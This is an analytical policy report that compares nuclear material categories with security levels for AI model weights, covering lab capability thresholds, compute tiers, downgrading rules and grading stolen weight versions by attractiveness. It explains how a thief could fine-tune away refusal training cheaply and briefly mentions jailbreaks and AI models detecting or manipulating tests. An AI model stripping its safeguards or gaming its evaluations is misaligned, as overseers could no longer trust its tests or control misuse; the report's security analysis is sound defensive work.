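An inspector can check the category of nuclear material by measurement, so a dispute about it would be easier to settle than the one over Anthropic's rating. Someone who rates a company at SL3 has to judge its defences against many kinds of attack, much as nuclear regulators judge whether a site could defeat its design basis threat.

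RAND says its levels do not imply what security outcomes a system requires. Rosen considers SL3 well below what is needed to protect against a capable state such as China. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic must therefore move to a higher level depends on what China could do with the models they hold.

The December ratings cover whole companies, although a company's models may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A nuclear site can keep Category I material in an inner area and Category III material under lighter protection elsewhere. An AI developer could likewise put its most capable internal model on an isolated network and leave an older one at SL3. The developer would then need a rule for deciding which models to isolate.

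## How a model is assigned to a level, and when it should move down

For nuclear material, the category table determines the level of protection. AI developers can instead use capability thresholds, which tie protection to what a model can do, or compute tiers, which tie it to how much computation went into training the model. The leading companies rely on capability thresholds in their own safety policies, while compute tiers are more common in schemes written with a regulator in mind.

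### Thresholds at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) named certain abilities in advance as thresholds, and a model that reached one had to move to a higher standard of protection. For example, a model required ASL-3 if it could give people with only basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If tests could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, Anthropic would treat it as having crossed. The testers had to assume that someone might steal the weights, so they had to test versions without refusal training and consider the extra software and training that a realistic attacker could add.

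The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and has four thresholds. For each one, it sets out what the company plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for the most dangerous models. For a model that could stand in for the few hundred specialists able to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, but promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3. It makes the same recommendation for models that could replace all of its researchers and engineers, while its own plan is to do ambitious research into better security. Anthropic's reason for the gap is that if one company stopped alone to build such protection, rivals with weaker protection would set the pace of development.

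Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) looks more like the nuclear table. It lists five critical capability levels and recommends a security level for each, using RAND's numbers and goals without its lists of measures. Three of the five concern misuse: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyber attacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. For all three, the framework recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with additional measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. This is higher than in the previous version, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The framework recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could do the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost.

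A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open up new ones, as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) explains. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. This distinction suits misuse by customers better than theft, because a thief can take a model that the company never releases. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the second version, reports that High abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement do trigger security controls. OpenAI had still not specified its response to a Critical ability.

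In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical ability in Astra, a model then in development. The Critical threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. By then OpenAI was revising the framework itself, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

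| Ability | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3; roughly SL4 recommended to the industry if the model replaces scarce experts | Level 2+ | Security controls from High |
| Cyber attack | No threshold | Level 2+ | Security controls from High, strengthened for Astra |
| Accelerating or automating AI research | Roughly SL4 recommended to the industry | SL3, then SL4 | Security controls from High |

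The companies disagree most about hacking. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyber attacks, but it goes no higher than level 2+, arguing that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage and that stronger security would slow innovation. OpenAI tightened its security for such a model as soon as it suspected the model had this ability. Two companies could get the same scores on the same tests and still choose different levels, because they expect different amounts of harm from a theft.

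Google DeepMind's reason for stopping at level 2+ for weapons of mass destruction is weaker. It argues that the people such a model would help most have few resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal it. Anthropic made a related argument in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3. It thought that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. But a criminal syndicate could steal the weights and publish them, which would give the model to people who could not have stolen it themselves.

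### Compute tiers

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven US security regimes, including the nuclear one, and sketched how the government could run one for AI. A developer would register its model and submit a self-assessment. The model would then go into a tier according to its risk, and the developer would submit a security plan for approval and inspection. The illustrative tiers are divided at 10²³ and 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the lower threshold in about seven hours and the upper one in about 290 days.

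Compute is much easier to measure than capability. An auditor can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Before training starts, a developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use, but it can't test the model's abilities until the model is at least partly trained. The early estimate matters because secure buildings and hardware take years to prepare. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal compliance, depends on compute thresholds even though the company's Preparedness Framework does not.

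Capability thresholds involve more judgement. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and words such as "substantially" and "severe" are open to interpretation. Anthropic revised at least one threshold in each of April, May and July 2026, and had the most difficulty with the one for automated research. A model can cross this threshold if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automated research is a plausible cause. For example, if a normal year's progress were equivalent to using nine times as much compute, a year at double the rate would be equivalent to using 81 times as much. The July revision added that AI help does not count if overall progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been far slower without that help.

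However, compute is a poor measure of danger. A model trained on biological data could help a terrorist far more than a much larger one trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP to forecast the weather. Companies also improve models after the main training run, through further training and software that lets models use tools, and these improvements may add much more to a model's abilities than to its compute total.

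Compute tiers would also be easier to evade. A developer could stop just below a threshold, as reactor designers do with fuel enriched to 19.75 percent. It could also distil a large model's outputs into a small one, whose own training may use only a fraction of the compute. A regulator could close this gap by adding the large model's compute to the small model's total, if it knew which model the outputs came from.

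Companies can evade capability thresholds by testing half-heartedly, because testers who don't try hard to get dangerous help from a model will probably not find much. The company that runs the tests also pays for the extra security, so it has a financial reason not to try hard. Google DeepMind warns that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them. Anthropic notes that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, a problem with no nuclear equivalent.

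Some measures fall between the two. Anthropic's 2025 policy used "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were additional operations. If a new method makes a model perform as well as one trained with four times the compute, its effective compute is four times as large. This reflects the danger better, but an auditor can't calculate it from chips and running time, and Anthropic described the measure as an open research question. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity reflects better methods as well as more compute, but it is weak evidence of a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen.

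Compute is most useful for deciding when to test. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic ran a full assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements to a finished model had accumulated, and used the results to set the level of protection. A regulator could use raw compute in the same way, requiring tests above a certain number of FLOP without assuming that this threshold separates dangerous models from safe ones.

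### How long a classification lasts

Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Two kilograms of it would lose only about 6 grams in a century, so a store will need guards for as long as it holds plutonium. The metal's usefulness in a bomb also does not depend on how much plutonium other people have.

To lower the category, someone has to change the material. For example, 10 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent contains 9 kg of uranium-235 and is in Category I. Mixing it with about 37 kg of natural uranium gives 47 kg at 19.75 percent, which contains about 9.3 kg of uranium-235 and is in Category III. A thief would need an enrichment plant to bring it back to 90 percent.

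The importance of a finished model's weights can change even though the weights stay the same. A model that is well ahead of every other when it is finished may be ordinary a year later. The Singapore Consensus gives a lag of several months for advanced open models, but this is a general figure and doesn't show when an open-weight model will have a particular dangerous ability. Companies may also keep models that are further ahead for their own use, and those would be the most valuable to steal.

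A model can also become more dangerous with age, as people find better ways to use it. Anthropic informally estimated in 2025 that improvements made after the main training run were equivalent to a threefold increase in compute each year. A thief could add many of these improvements to an old model. A test done at release may therefore understate what a model can do later, which is why Anthropic's policy required reassessing existing models as well as assessing new ones.

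### The same ability with less compute

Compute thresholds go out of date because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose that an ability to help build a biological weapon first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and that training efficiency triples every year. A developer would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce the same ability after one year, and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. If the upper tier starts at 10²⁶, the later models fall below it, although a thief could do the same harm with them as with the original.

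The new model would fall below 10²³ FLOP, and so into the bottom tier, a little over six years after the first. The 2025 policy put the gain from more efficient training methods at about 2.8 times a year, close to the tripling assumed here. If the informal threefold gain from later improvements also applied in full, the two gains together would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 8.4 each year, and the ability would reach the bottom tier in a little over three years. These are estimates of general progress, and a specific ability could spread faster or slower.

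A regulator could lower the line every year to match. But the scheme would then cover more and more developers, including universities and small companies that could not afford SL3. Alternatively, it could raise the line as the largest training runs grow, so that the top tier always holds only a handful of frontier models. Anthropic's 2025 policy cited an estimate that the compute used for frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year between about 2018 and May 2024. If that rate continued and efficiency tripled each year, the three possible lines would separate quickly:

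| Years later | Line that follows the ability | Fixed line | Line that follows the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 7.4 × 10²⁷ |

After two years, the threshold that follows the frontier is about 160 times as high as the one that follows the ability, and the fixed threshold is between them. A regulator needs to know why it wants to protect models before it can decide which way to move the threshold.

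### A lead that fades and a danger that may not

One reason to protect a model is to keep a strategic lead, which a company wants over its competitors and a government may want over other countries. This reason weakens as rivals catch up. If a foreign laboratory already has a better model, it would gain little by stealing last year's model. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly about such leads, since it covers fields in which fast progress could upset the global balance of power.

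Another reason to protect a model from theft is that it could help someone do great harm. A competitor's progress doesn't reduce this danger. It diminishes only if defences improve, and they improve faster in some fields than in others. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as software makers use similar models to find and repair the same flaws. In biology, Anthropic saw no clear reason in 2025 to expect defences to improve enough to offset the new danger, and Google DeepMind also says that some biological weapons are hard to defend against. Protection against theft could therefore relax sooner for an ability to hack than for an ability to design pathogens.

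The case for protecting a model also weakens if its dangerous ability is already public. The danger is just as great, but guarding one more model does little to reduce it, because an attacker can download an equivalent one. Open weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. A model that a rival offers only through its own computers is different, even if its safeguards are weak, because the rival can strengthen them or withdraw the model.

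Protecting a model is still worthwhile when a rival's model is weakly guarded. Suppose two companies hold equally dangerous models and each independently has a 30 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 51 percent. If one company reduces its own risk to 5 percent, the overall chance falls to about 34 percent, which is still too high but a substantial improvement. If the other model's weights were free to download, the same effort would not keep the dangerous capability from attackers.

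### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold compares a model with a fixed starting point. To judge help with weapons, Anthropic's 2025 policy compared what an attacker could do with full access to the model against what the same person could do with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic's current threshold for new chemical and biological weapons also gives 2023 as an example of the starting point, and Google DeepMind measures misuse against a world without generative AI. A fixed starting point prevents danger from building up unnoticed. If each year's model raised an attacker's chance of success by a fifth over the previous year's, no single year's increase would look alarming, but after five years the chance would be about two and a half times as high.

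Under a relative threshold, the protection a model needs depends partly on what other developers have done. All three companies now allow for this in some form, and Anthropic has changed the most. It originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protection in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. By 2025, a footnote in its policy allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Since February 2026, it has treated the strictest protections mainly as recommendations for all developers.

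Google DeepMind may accept a security level below the recommended one if comparable public models have weaker security, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It may also consider its existing security adequate if it is at least as strong as what others apply to similar models. OpenAI has also said that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*).

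The argument for relative thresholds is that security is a burden, and a company that takes it on alone may achieve little. Google DeepMind writes that its recommendations will work only if the whole field applies them. Anthropic fears that careful companies would fall behind and lose influence over how AI develops. Both points are reasonable when an equivalent model is already free to download.

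They are much less persuasive when every company compares itself with the others. If all the leading developers were at about SL3, each could call SL3 adequate for a model that ought to have SL4, because the others were no more secure. This could easily happen, since OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3. The companies could then use the rule to justify whatever they were already doing, and none would have a reason to improve first.

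Relative thresholds can also raise protection. Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it is past the company's automated-research threshold. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic has promised to match their overall reduction of risk. If it is clearly ahead of everyone with such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case itself. But Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether either situation applies. A company knows little about its rivals' security, and it has a financial interest in assuming the worst about them.

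Anthropic has a partial remedy. Its risk reports normally need approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make the argument visible and somewhat harder to use, but the people who approve the report still belong to the company or help govern it.

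### Review and downgrading

Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's interval fits the pace of change better. If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third between annual reviews, and open-weight models may catch up with the frontier in less than a year. The nuclear table is revised slowly, as with HALEU, and that pace would not suit AI models. However, a company that can rewrite a threshold every few months can also move it when a new model is about to cross it.

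These reviews are better suited to deciding when protection should rise than when it should fall. Google DeepMind gives reasons for lowering a level, but doesn't specify how similar a public model has to be or who should make the comparison. A more exact rule could reuse the tests that put a developer's model in a high level. The developer would run them on both its own model and an open-weight model, with the refusal training removed from both. If the open-weight model did at least as well on every dangerous ability, the developer could ask to move its own model down. An independent body would repeat the tests, because a favourable result would save the developer money.

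Under such a rule, a single open release could lower the protection of every comparable model in the world, including those of companies that thought the release reckless. A nuclear site's category does not fall when another country guards its own plutonium badly. The rule would also give a company that wanted to spend less on security a reason to welcome a rival's open release, or to publish a model itself.

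Two models with the same test score can also differ in ways that matter to an attacker, and the closed one may have a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test. The rule should therefore require a waiting period, so that researchers have time to discover what people can do with the open-weight model. When one reason for protecting a model lapses, the rule should still count the others. If a model no longer gives its owner a lead but could still help someone make a pathogen that no public model could help them make, its level should stay where it is.

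Relaxing a model's security too early is usually a worse mistake than relaxing it too late. A developer that protects a model for a year too long wastes money but can still relax its security later. If it relaxes security too soon, it may lose the weights, and stronger security afterwards won't get them back. This is a reason to downgrade slowly, one level at a time, unless waiting has very large drawbacks.

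Keeping an old model at a high security level may cost quite little. High security is expensive mainly because customers and researchers need to use the model. Once a company retires the model, hardly anyone needs access, so the weights can stay in encrypted storage with no network connection. The company could also delete them, which Anthropic named in 2025 as the last resort for a model it could not protect adequately. Downgrading matters most for older models still in commercial use, since these would otherwise take up guards, staff and specialized hardware that newer models need.

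## Attractiveness of nuclear material and of model weights

A nuclear site may hold plutonium as metal, oxide powder and residue in scrap, and an AI developer may hold several versions of one model. A thief would value some of these forms and versions more than others. The international category table ignores most such differences in nuclear material, but since 1980 the US Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, has graded its material by attractiveness as well as quantity.

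### Attractiveness, quantity and consequence

*Material Attractiveness and the Part 73 Rulemaking with a Focus on RTRs* (Rivers, 2014), a presentation by an NRC official, contrasts 5 kg of highly enriched uranium metal with 5 kg of highly enriched uranium in soil. The NRC's table treats the two alike. The worst consequence is also the same, since a bomb made with uranium recovered from the soil would do as much damage as one made with the metal. But the soil would take a thief much more work. If uranium makes up 1 percent of it, the thief would have to carry off half a tonne and extract the uranium chemically to get what someone who stole the metal would already have.

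Attractiveness measures this difference. It depends on the material's form and the work needed to convert it, but not on the amount. A gram of plutonium metal is in a highly attractive form, although it is too little to make a bomb.

In a passage that Rivers quotes, Revision 5 of the IAEA's recommendations bases a graded approach partly on the material's physical and chemical form and its degree of dilution. The table in Revision 5 has no column for either.

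### The Department of Energy's table

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023) explains the purpose of what the department calls graded safeguards. The tightest control goes to the types and quantities of material that "can be most effectively used in a nuclear explosive device". In August 2026 the department replaced this order and seven others with a single one, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), which keeps the same levels and quantities. For uranium-235 they are:

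| Level | Examples | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Assembled weapons and test devices | Any quantity | None | None | None |
| B | Metal, weapon components, directly convertible material | 5 kg or more | 1 kg to under 5 kg | 0.4 kg to under 1 kg | Under 0.4 kg |
| C | Oxides, fuel elements, stronger solutions | 20 kg or more | 6 kg to under 20 kg | 2 kg to under 6 kg | Under 2 kg |
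| D | Weaker solutions, residues that need extensive reprocessing | None | 50 kg or more | 8 kg to under 50 kg | Under 8 kg |
| E | Highly irradiated forms, very weak solutions, uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | None | None | None | Any reportable quantity |

The limits for plutonium are lower. Category I starts at 2 kg for level B and 6 kg for level C. At level D, the highest category is II, which starts at 16 kg. Category IV is an extra class below the three international ones.

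An operator first finds the material's attractiveness level and then uses its quantity to find the category. Five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium are in Category I as metal, Category III as an oxide, and Category IV as a residue that needs extensive reprocessing. The international table would put all three in Category I.

Stores often contain material at more than one attractiveness level. Under the 2023 order, an operator with a significant amount of level B material counted each kilogram of uranium-235 at level C as a quarter of a kilogram at level B. The fraction for plutonium was a third, and the 2026 order keeps both fractions. For example, a store might hold 3 kg of uranium-235 as metal (level B) and 8 kg as oxide (level C). Each lot alone is in Category II, but 3 kg plus a quarter of 8 kg is 5 kg, which puts the store in Category I.

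The 2023 order gave a store containing both uranium and plutonium the higher of the two materials' separate categories, without adding their quantities together. A store with 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium, both as metal, would have been in Category II, whereas the NRC's formula puts it in Category I. The two agencies also disagree about HALEU, which can reach Category II under the NRC's rules but stays in Category IV under the department's, whatever the quantity. The department's new order kept HALEU in Category IV six weeks after the NRC proposed stronger protection for it.

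Department officials can consider more than the category when deciding how to protect material. They can require an analysis of roll-up, the department's term for a thief gathering several small lots into one large one, and can consult a committee on the risk of a particular material.

Assigning a level is harder than measuring a quantity because it requires judgments, such as how much reprocessing is "extensive". For a residue containing 15 kg of uranium-235, that judgment could decide whether it falls in Category II or Category III, and Category III would save the operator money. Wilkey and Crawford treated the choice of a level as a problem in its own right in *Graded Safeguards*. Under the 2023 order, a designated federal official made the final decision when people disagreed. A footnote to the table in the 2026 order describes the entries as "examples only" and directs sites to add their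 own.

### Scores from the national laboratories

Researchers at three US national laboratories, working for the Department of Energy, tried to measure attractiveness numerically. *The Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles for Various Proliferation* (Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues, 2009) presents formulas that combine several properties of a material into one score, called a figure of merit. The main formula uses the material's critical mass (the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction), heat output and radiation. The score falls as any of these rises, because a thief then needs more material or finds it harder to handle.

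They set the scale using limits that regulators already used, including 20 percent for low-enriched uranium and 80 percent for plutonium-238. A score above 2 means that a weapon-maker would prefer the material, a score between 1 and 2 means that it is still attractive, and a score below 1 counts as unattractive. These bands correspond to the department's levels B to E. Weapons experts at Los Alamos and Livermore reviewed the formulas and agreed that they capture the dominant factors as well as an unclassified method can, though they leave out some smaller ones.

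A figure of merit and a department level can differ for the same material. The level depends on the form in which a site stores the material, so plutonium metal is at level B and plutonium oxide at level C. Apart from radiation, the figure of merit describes the metal that a thief would have after conversion. A high figure of merit for plutonium in an awkward form therefore means that converting it would be worth the effort.

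### Reactor-grade plutonium

Plutonium from used power station fuel has a different mixture of isotopes from plutonium made for weapons, and it gives off more heat and more neutrons. Some people have concluded that it is useless in a weapon, which would be a reason to guard it less strictly.

Bathke and colleagues traced this belief to the question of whether plutonium would suit a relatively unadvanced state that wants a reliably high explosive yield, which describes very few weapon-makers. They intended their second formula for such a state. It adds a penalty for neutrons, and reactor-grade plutonium scores badly on it. A terrorist group would be satisfied with any nuclear yield, because even a poor one would usually far exceed that of a conventional explosive. On the main formula, plutonium scored above 1 both when plutonium-239 made up more than 90 percent of it and when it made up only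 20 to 50 percent.

The choice of formula matters a great deal for proposals to make plutonium unattractive by adding plutonium-238, which is intensely hot. The required share of plutonium-238 was 8 percent under the second formula but 80 percent under the main one, and the researchers knew of no sustainable source for that much. A regulator who relied on the second formula could therefore reduce protection for plutonium that a terrorist group would still want. The international table avoids this mistake by treating nearly all plutonium alike, and the case for giving reactor-grade plutonium lighter protection against theft is weak.

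### Diluted material

The case for lighter protection is stronger when the material is diluted, because a thief has to move more of it and then purify it. The NRC's staff spent years trying to turn this into a rule. In *Material Categorization and Future Fuel Cycle Facility Security-Related Rulemaking*, Borchardt (2009) asked the agency's commissioners for early direction on an approach based on attractiveness. By the time Rivers and Bukharin (2013) wrote *Material Attractiveness and Categorization Activities at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the staff had settled on dilution as the main attribute, after analysis by Los Alamos and the agency.

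The first version had four levels, which depended partly on whether someone could convert a compound to metal in a single step. According to Rivers, early commenters called the approach technically sound but were concerned about its complexity and about treating metals and compounds differently. The staff then merged the top two levels. In the revised table, material containing less than 20 percent uranium or plutonium by weight could never be in Category I, no matter how much a site had.

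That led to a more serious objection. Material would drop to a lower category, which looked like a significant reduction in security, and a site could hold a very large amount of diluted plutonium without Category I protection. Rivers does not identify the critics, but their point about large amounts is a good one, because dilution makes a bomb's worth of plutonium heavier but does not remove any of it.

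By August 2014, the staff had decided to keep the existing categories, which show how bad the consequences could be, and to adjust the level of protection according to how diluted the material was. Guards would have to keep undiluted Category I material from leaving the site. If the material made up between 1 and 20 percent of the total weight, they could instead detect the theft immediately, pursue the thief and recover the material. Below 1 percent, detection and recovery would be enough for every category. Rivers expected the scheme to encourage sites to dilute their material.

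The final rule was due in October 2018, but two months before that date the commissioners asked for a narrower one (Reed, 2023, *Status Update on SECY Option Paper for Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear*). In 2019 the staff recommended dropping it. The NRC returned to the idea in its proposed rule of June 2026, which would let sites with Category II material use protection "commensurate to the attractiveness of the material".

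### When a low score looks like safety

Bathke and colleagues also calculated the effect of dilution. For plutonium from typical used fuel, the mixture had to be more than 80 percent uranium before its score fell below 1. They noted that they had not considered what would happen if an adversary purified the mixture. This is a large omission if the score is used to set protection, because a thief would obviously try to purify it.

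They stressed that a material is not "proliferation-proof" just because a weapon-maker would prefer another. They found no method of reprocessing fuel whose product justified weaker protection, and they recommended the highest levels of physical protection against theft for all material that can sustain a chain reaction.

It is odd to publish a scale of attractiveness and then recommend the highest protection for everything on it, especially when the department's own table gives less protection at lower levels. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a low level means that a thief would need longer to use the material. Diluted plutonium is still dangerous, but the police have more time to recover it. The NRC staff's 2014 plan followed this reasoning by replacing containment with pursuit and recovery. If nobody could recover the material in time, a low level would be a poor reason to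 reduce protection.

### Factors for model weights

None of the AI security schemes discussed so far grades weights by their form. The following grading is original to this report. It has five factors and is modelled on the nuclear levels.

Capability is what the model can do when run without restrictions. It is the nearest equivalent to a material's isotopes, and companies already measure it with their capability thresholds. The other four factors describe the work that remains between the theft and the first harmful use.

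Completeness matters because a large model processes text in a long series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. If a thief is missing several layers from the middle, the model will probably produce nonsense. Half of a model's weights may therefore be useless to a thief, unlike half of the plutonium needed for a bomb, which leaves only the other half to obtain.

How easily a thief can run stolen weights depends on how the developer stored them. Widely available software can load a common file format, but weights arranged for a company's own chips and programs need some engineering first. An encrypted file is useless without the key. However, the developer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encryption lowers the attractiveness of a stored copy much more than that of one in use.

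The last two factors are where the safeguards are and how easily a thief can remove them. A thief only has to remove trained safeguards, such as refusals, because filters stay on the developer's computers.

### Removing trained safeguards

A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests by giving it many examples and rewarding refusals. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of the relevant information in its weights. A thief can reverse the change with further training on examples in which the model complies.

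The cost of training rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a thief needs 15 million to undo its refusals. The thief would use about a millionth of the original computing power. A millionth of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 is $78. The 15 million figure is an assumption, but a thief who needed a hundred times as many tokens would still spend less than $10,000 on computing. Skilled labour and failed attempts would add to the cost, but not enough to deter a criminal syndicate.

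A developer can make a stolen model harder to misuse by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. More training cannot uncover knowledge the model never learned, so the thief has to collect suitable texts and train the model on them. This would stop many amateurs, but it would do less against a state whose own weapons scientists already have the texts, or against anyone who can find the right documents and include them in a question.

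Claims that a safeguard resists removal need the same caution as a low figure of merit. Different chemists can measure how diluted a sample of plutonium is and get the same result, but a developer can only report that its testers failed to remove a safeguard. Someone else may succeed a month later with a better method, and if they publish it, anyone who has stolen the weights can use it.

### Five versions of one model

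A developer's data centres may hold several forms of a model's weights at the same time. The full model is the finished version that customers use, with its refusal training. Researchers keep another version without safety training to find out what the model can do. A compressed copy stores each number less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so it takes up a quarter of the space but loses some ability. An early checkpoint is a copy the developer saved partway through training in case of a fault. A fragment is one part of the finished weights, such as the share held by a single machine.

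| Version | Ability | Work left for the thief | Value to a criminal group | Value to a state laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Highest | Removing refusals | High, if the group has the hardware | Very high |
| Without safety training | Highest | Almost none | Very high, if the group has the hardware | Very high |
| Compressed copy | Somewhat lower | Removing refusals | Possibly the highest | High |
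| Early checkpoint | Much lower | Most of the training | Very low | Low to moderate |
| Fragment | None by itself | Obtaining or rebuilding the rest | Almost none | Low, unless it can get the rest |

Some of the ranking by attractiveness is clear. The version without safety training is at least as attractive as the full model to anyone who wants to misuse it, because it has the same abilities and needs less work. A developer should therefore guard it at least as well, even though it is not a product and researchers may want to use it freely. A single fragment of the weights ranks at or near the bottom for every thief.

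Whether the compressed copy is more attractive than the full model depends on the thief. A state laboratory with its own data centre could run either, so it would prefer the full model, which is slightly stronger. A criminal group with a few rented machines might only be able to run the compressed copy, which would then be worth more to the group.

Early checkpoints are of limited use to a thief, even a state. If the developer saved the checkpoint after a tenth of the training, the thief still has to do the other nine tenths. Only a thief that could almost afford to train the model from the beginning can finish it. The checkpoint may also reveal something about the developer's methods, which would help a rival laboratory but not a criminal group. But a checkpoint from the last days of the main run belongs near the top of the table, because it has nearly all of the model's knowledge and may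 not have any refusal training yet.

Fragments of model weights need a rule like the department's roll-up rule. If ten machines each hold a different tenth of the weights and the same password opens all of them, a thief who can reach one can probably reach the rest, so the developer should protect each machine as if it held the whole model. Separate passwords and separate staff would justify counting the fragments individually. Unlike two lots of plutonium, two copies of the same fragment are no more useful to a thief than one. A capable laboratory might also manage with an incomplete set of weights. With 95 percent of them, it could perhaps train replacements for the missing layers at a small fraction of the original cost.

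Different thieves would rank the versions differently, so a developer has to decide whose ranking to use. Bathke and colleagues faced the same question with terrorist groups and states, and recommended protecting each material according to the highest attractiveness it has for either. A developer could likewise protect each version of the weights according to its highest value to any attacker the developer has undertaken to stop. The compressed copy would then get the same protection as the full model, because a developer trying to keep out states also has to keep out criminals.

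### How much of the work is already done

The nuclear attractiveness levels are useful because it is hard to convert material from one level to a more attractive one. The Category I limit for uranium-235 is 5 kg for metal and 20 kg for oxide, and material at level D never reaches Category I. A thief who steals less attractive material needs chemical equipment, trained people and time to process it, and then still has to build the weapon. The Los Alamos study behind the NRC's plan modelled acquisition, processing and weapon-making as separate stages.

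The developer of a finished AI model has already done most of the processing. A competent team with the right hardware may be within days of harmful use whether it has the full model, the version without safety training or the compressed copy. Copying the five levels of the nuclear table would therefore create too many levels at the top. A scale for weights probably needs only two levels, one for versions that a thief could use after minor work and one for versions that would need a large training effort or a missing part.

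Grading works much better for early checkpoints and small fragments. To turn them into a frontier model, a thief would still need rare skills and a very large data centre, an obstacle roughly comparable to the difficulty of processing stolen nuclear material. A developer could store them under lighter protection with reasonable confidence, as long as it checked that nobody could combine the fragments.

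The contrast with nuclear material also depends on what the thief wants to do. A model that can find and exploit software flaws can begin an attack as soon as it runs. For a biological weapon, the model supplies instructions, but someone still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. The thief therefore still needs rare skills after the theft, as a thief with plutonium metal does. This is only partly reassuring, because a model crosses the companies' thresholds for biology by reducing the skill its user needs.

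Lighter protection for diluted plutonium also relies on the chance to recover it while the thief is still processing it. A developer is unlikely to recover a copied file, so even a safeguard that took a thief six months to remove would only postpone the harm. The NRC's staff wanted to reward sites for diluting their material, and an AI regulator might want to reward developers for safeguards that are hard to remove. It could do so without relaxing protection against theft, for example by placing fewer restrictions on releasing the model to customers. Rules on theft protection would be safer if they gave credit only for what the thief does not get, such as a decryption key or most of the layers.

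## Radiation, computing power and file size as barriers

Used reactor fuel gives off intense radiation that endangers anyone who tries to steal it. Regulators call such fuel self-protecting and allow lighter protection for it. Model weights are harmless to handle, but a thief needs costly chips to run them and time to copy them out of a data centre. A developer might therefore hope to guard very large models less strictly.

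### The threshold of 1 gray per hour

The gray measures how much radiation energy a body absorbs. In the category table that the NRC reproduces from Revision 5, fuel that was in Category I or II before it went into a reactor may move down one category while its unshielded radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at 1 metre. At or below that rate, it counts as unirradiated. For example, a research reactor's used fuel containing 8 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is in Category I by quantity, but the operator can protect it as Category II while its radiation is above the threshold. US rules then require the operator to detect a theft early, but not to prevent it.

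The table lists used fuel from ordinary power stations separately, in Category II. This category is based on the needs of international transport, and a state may choose a different one for fuel that stays within its borders.

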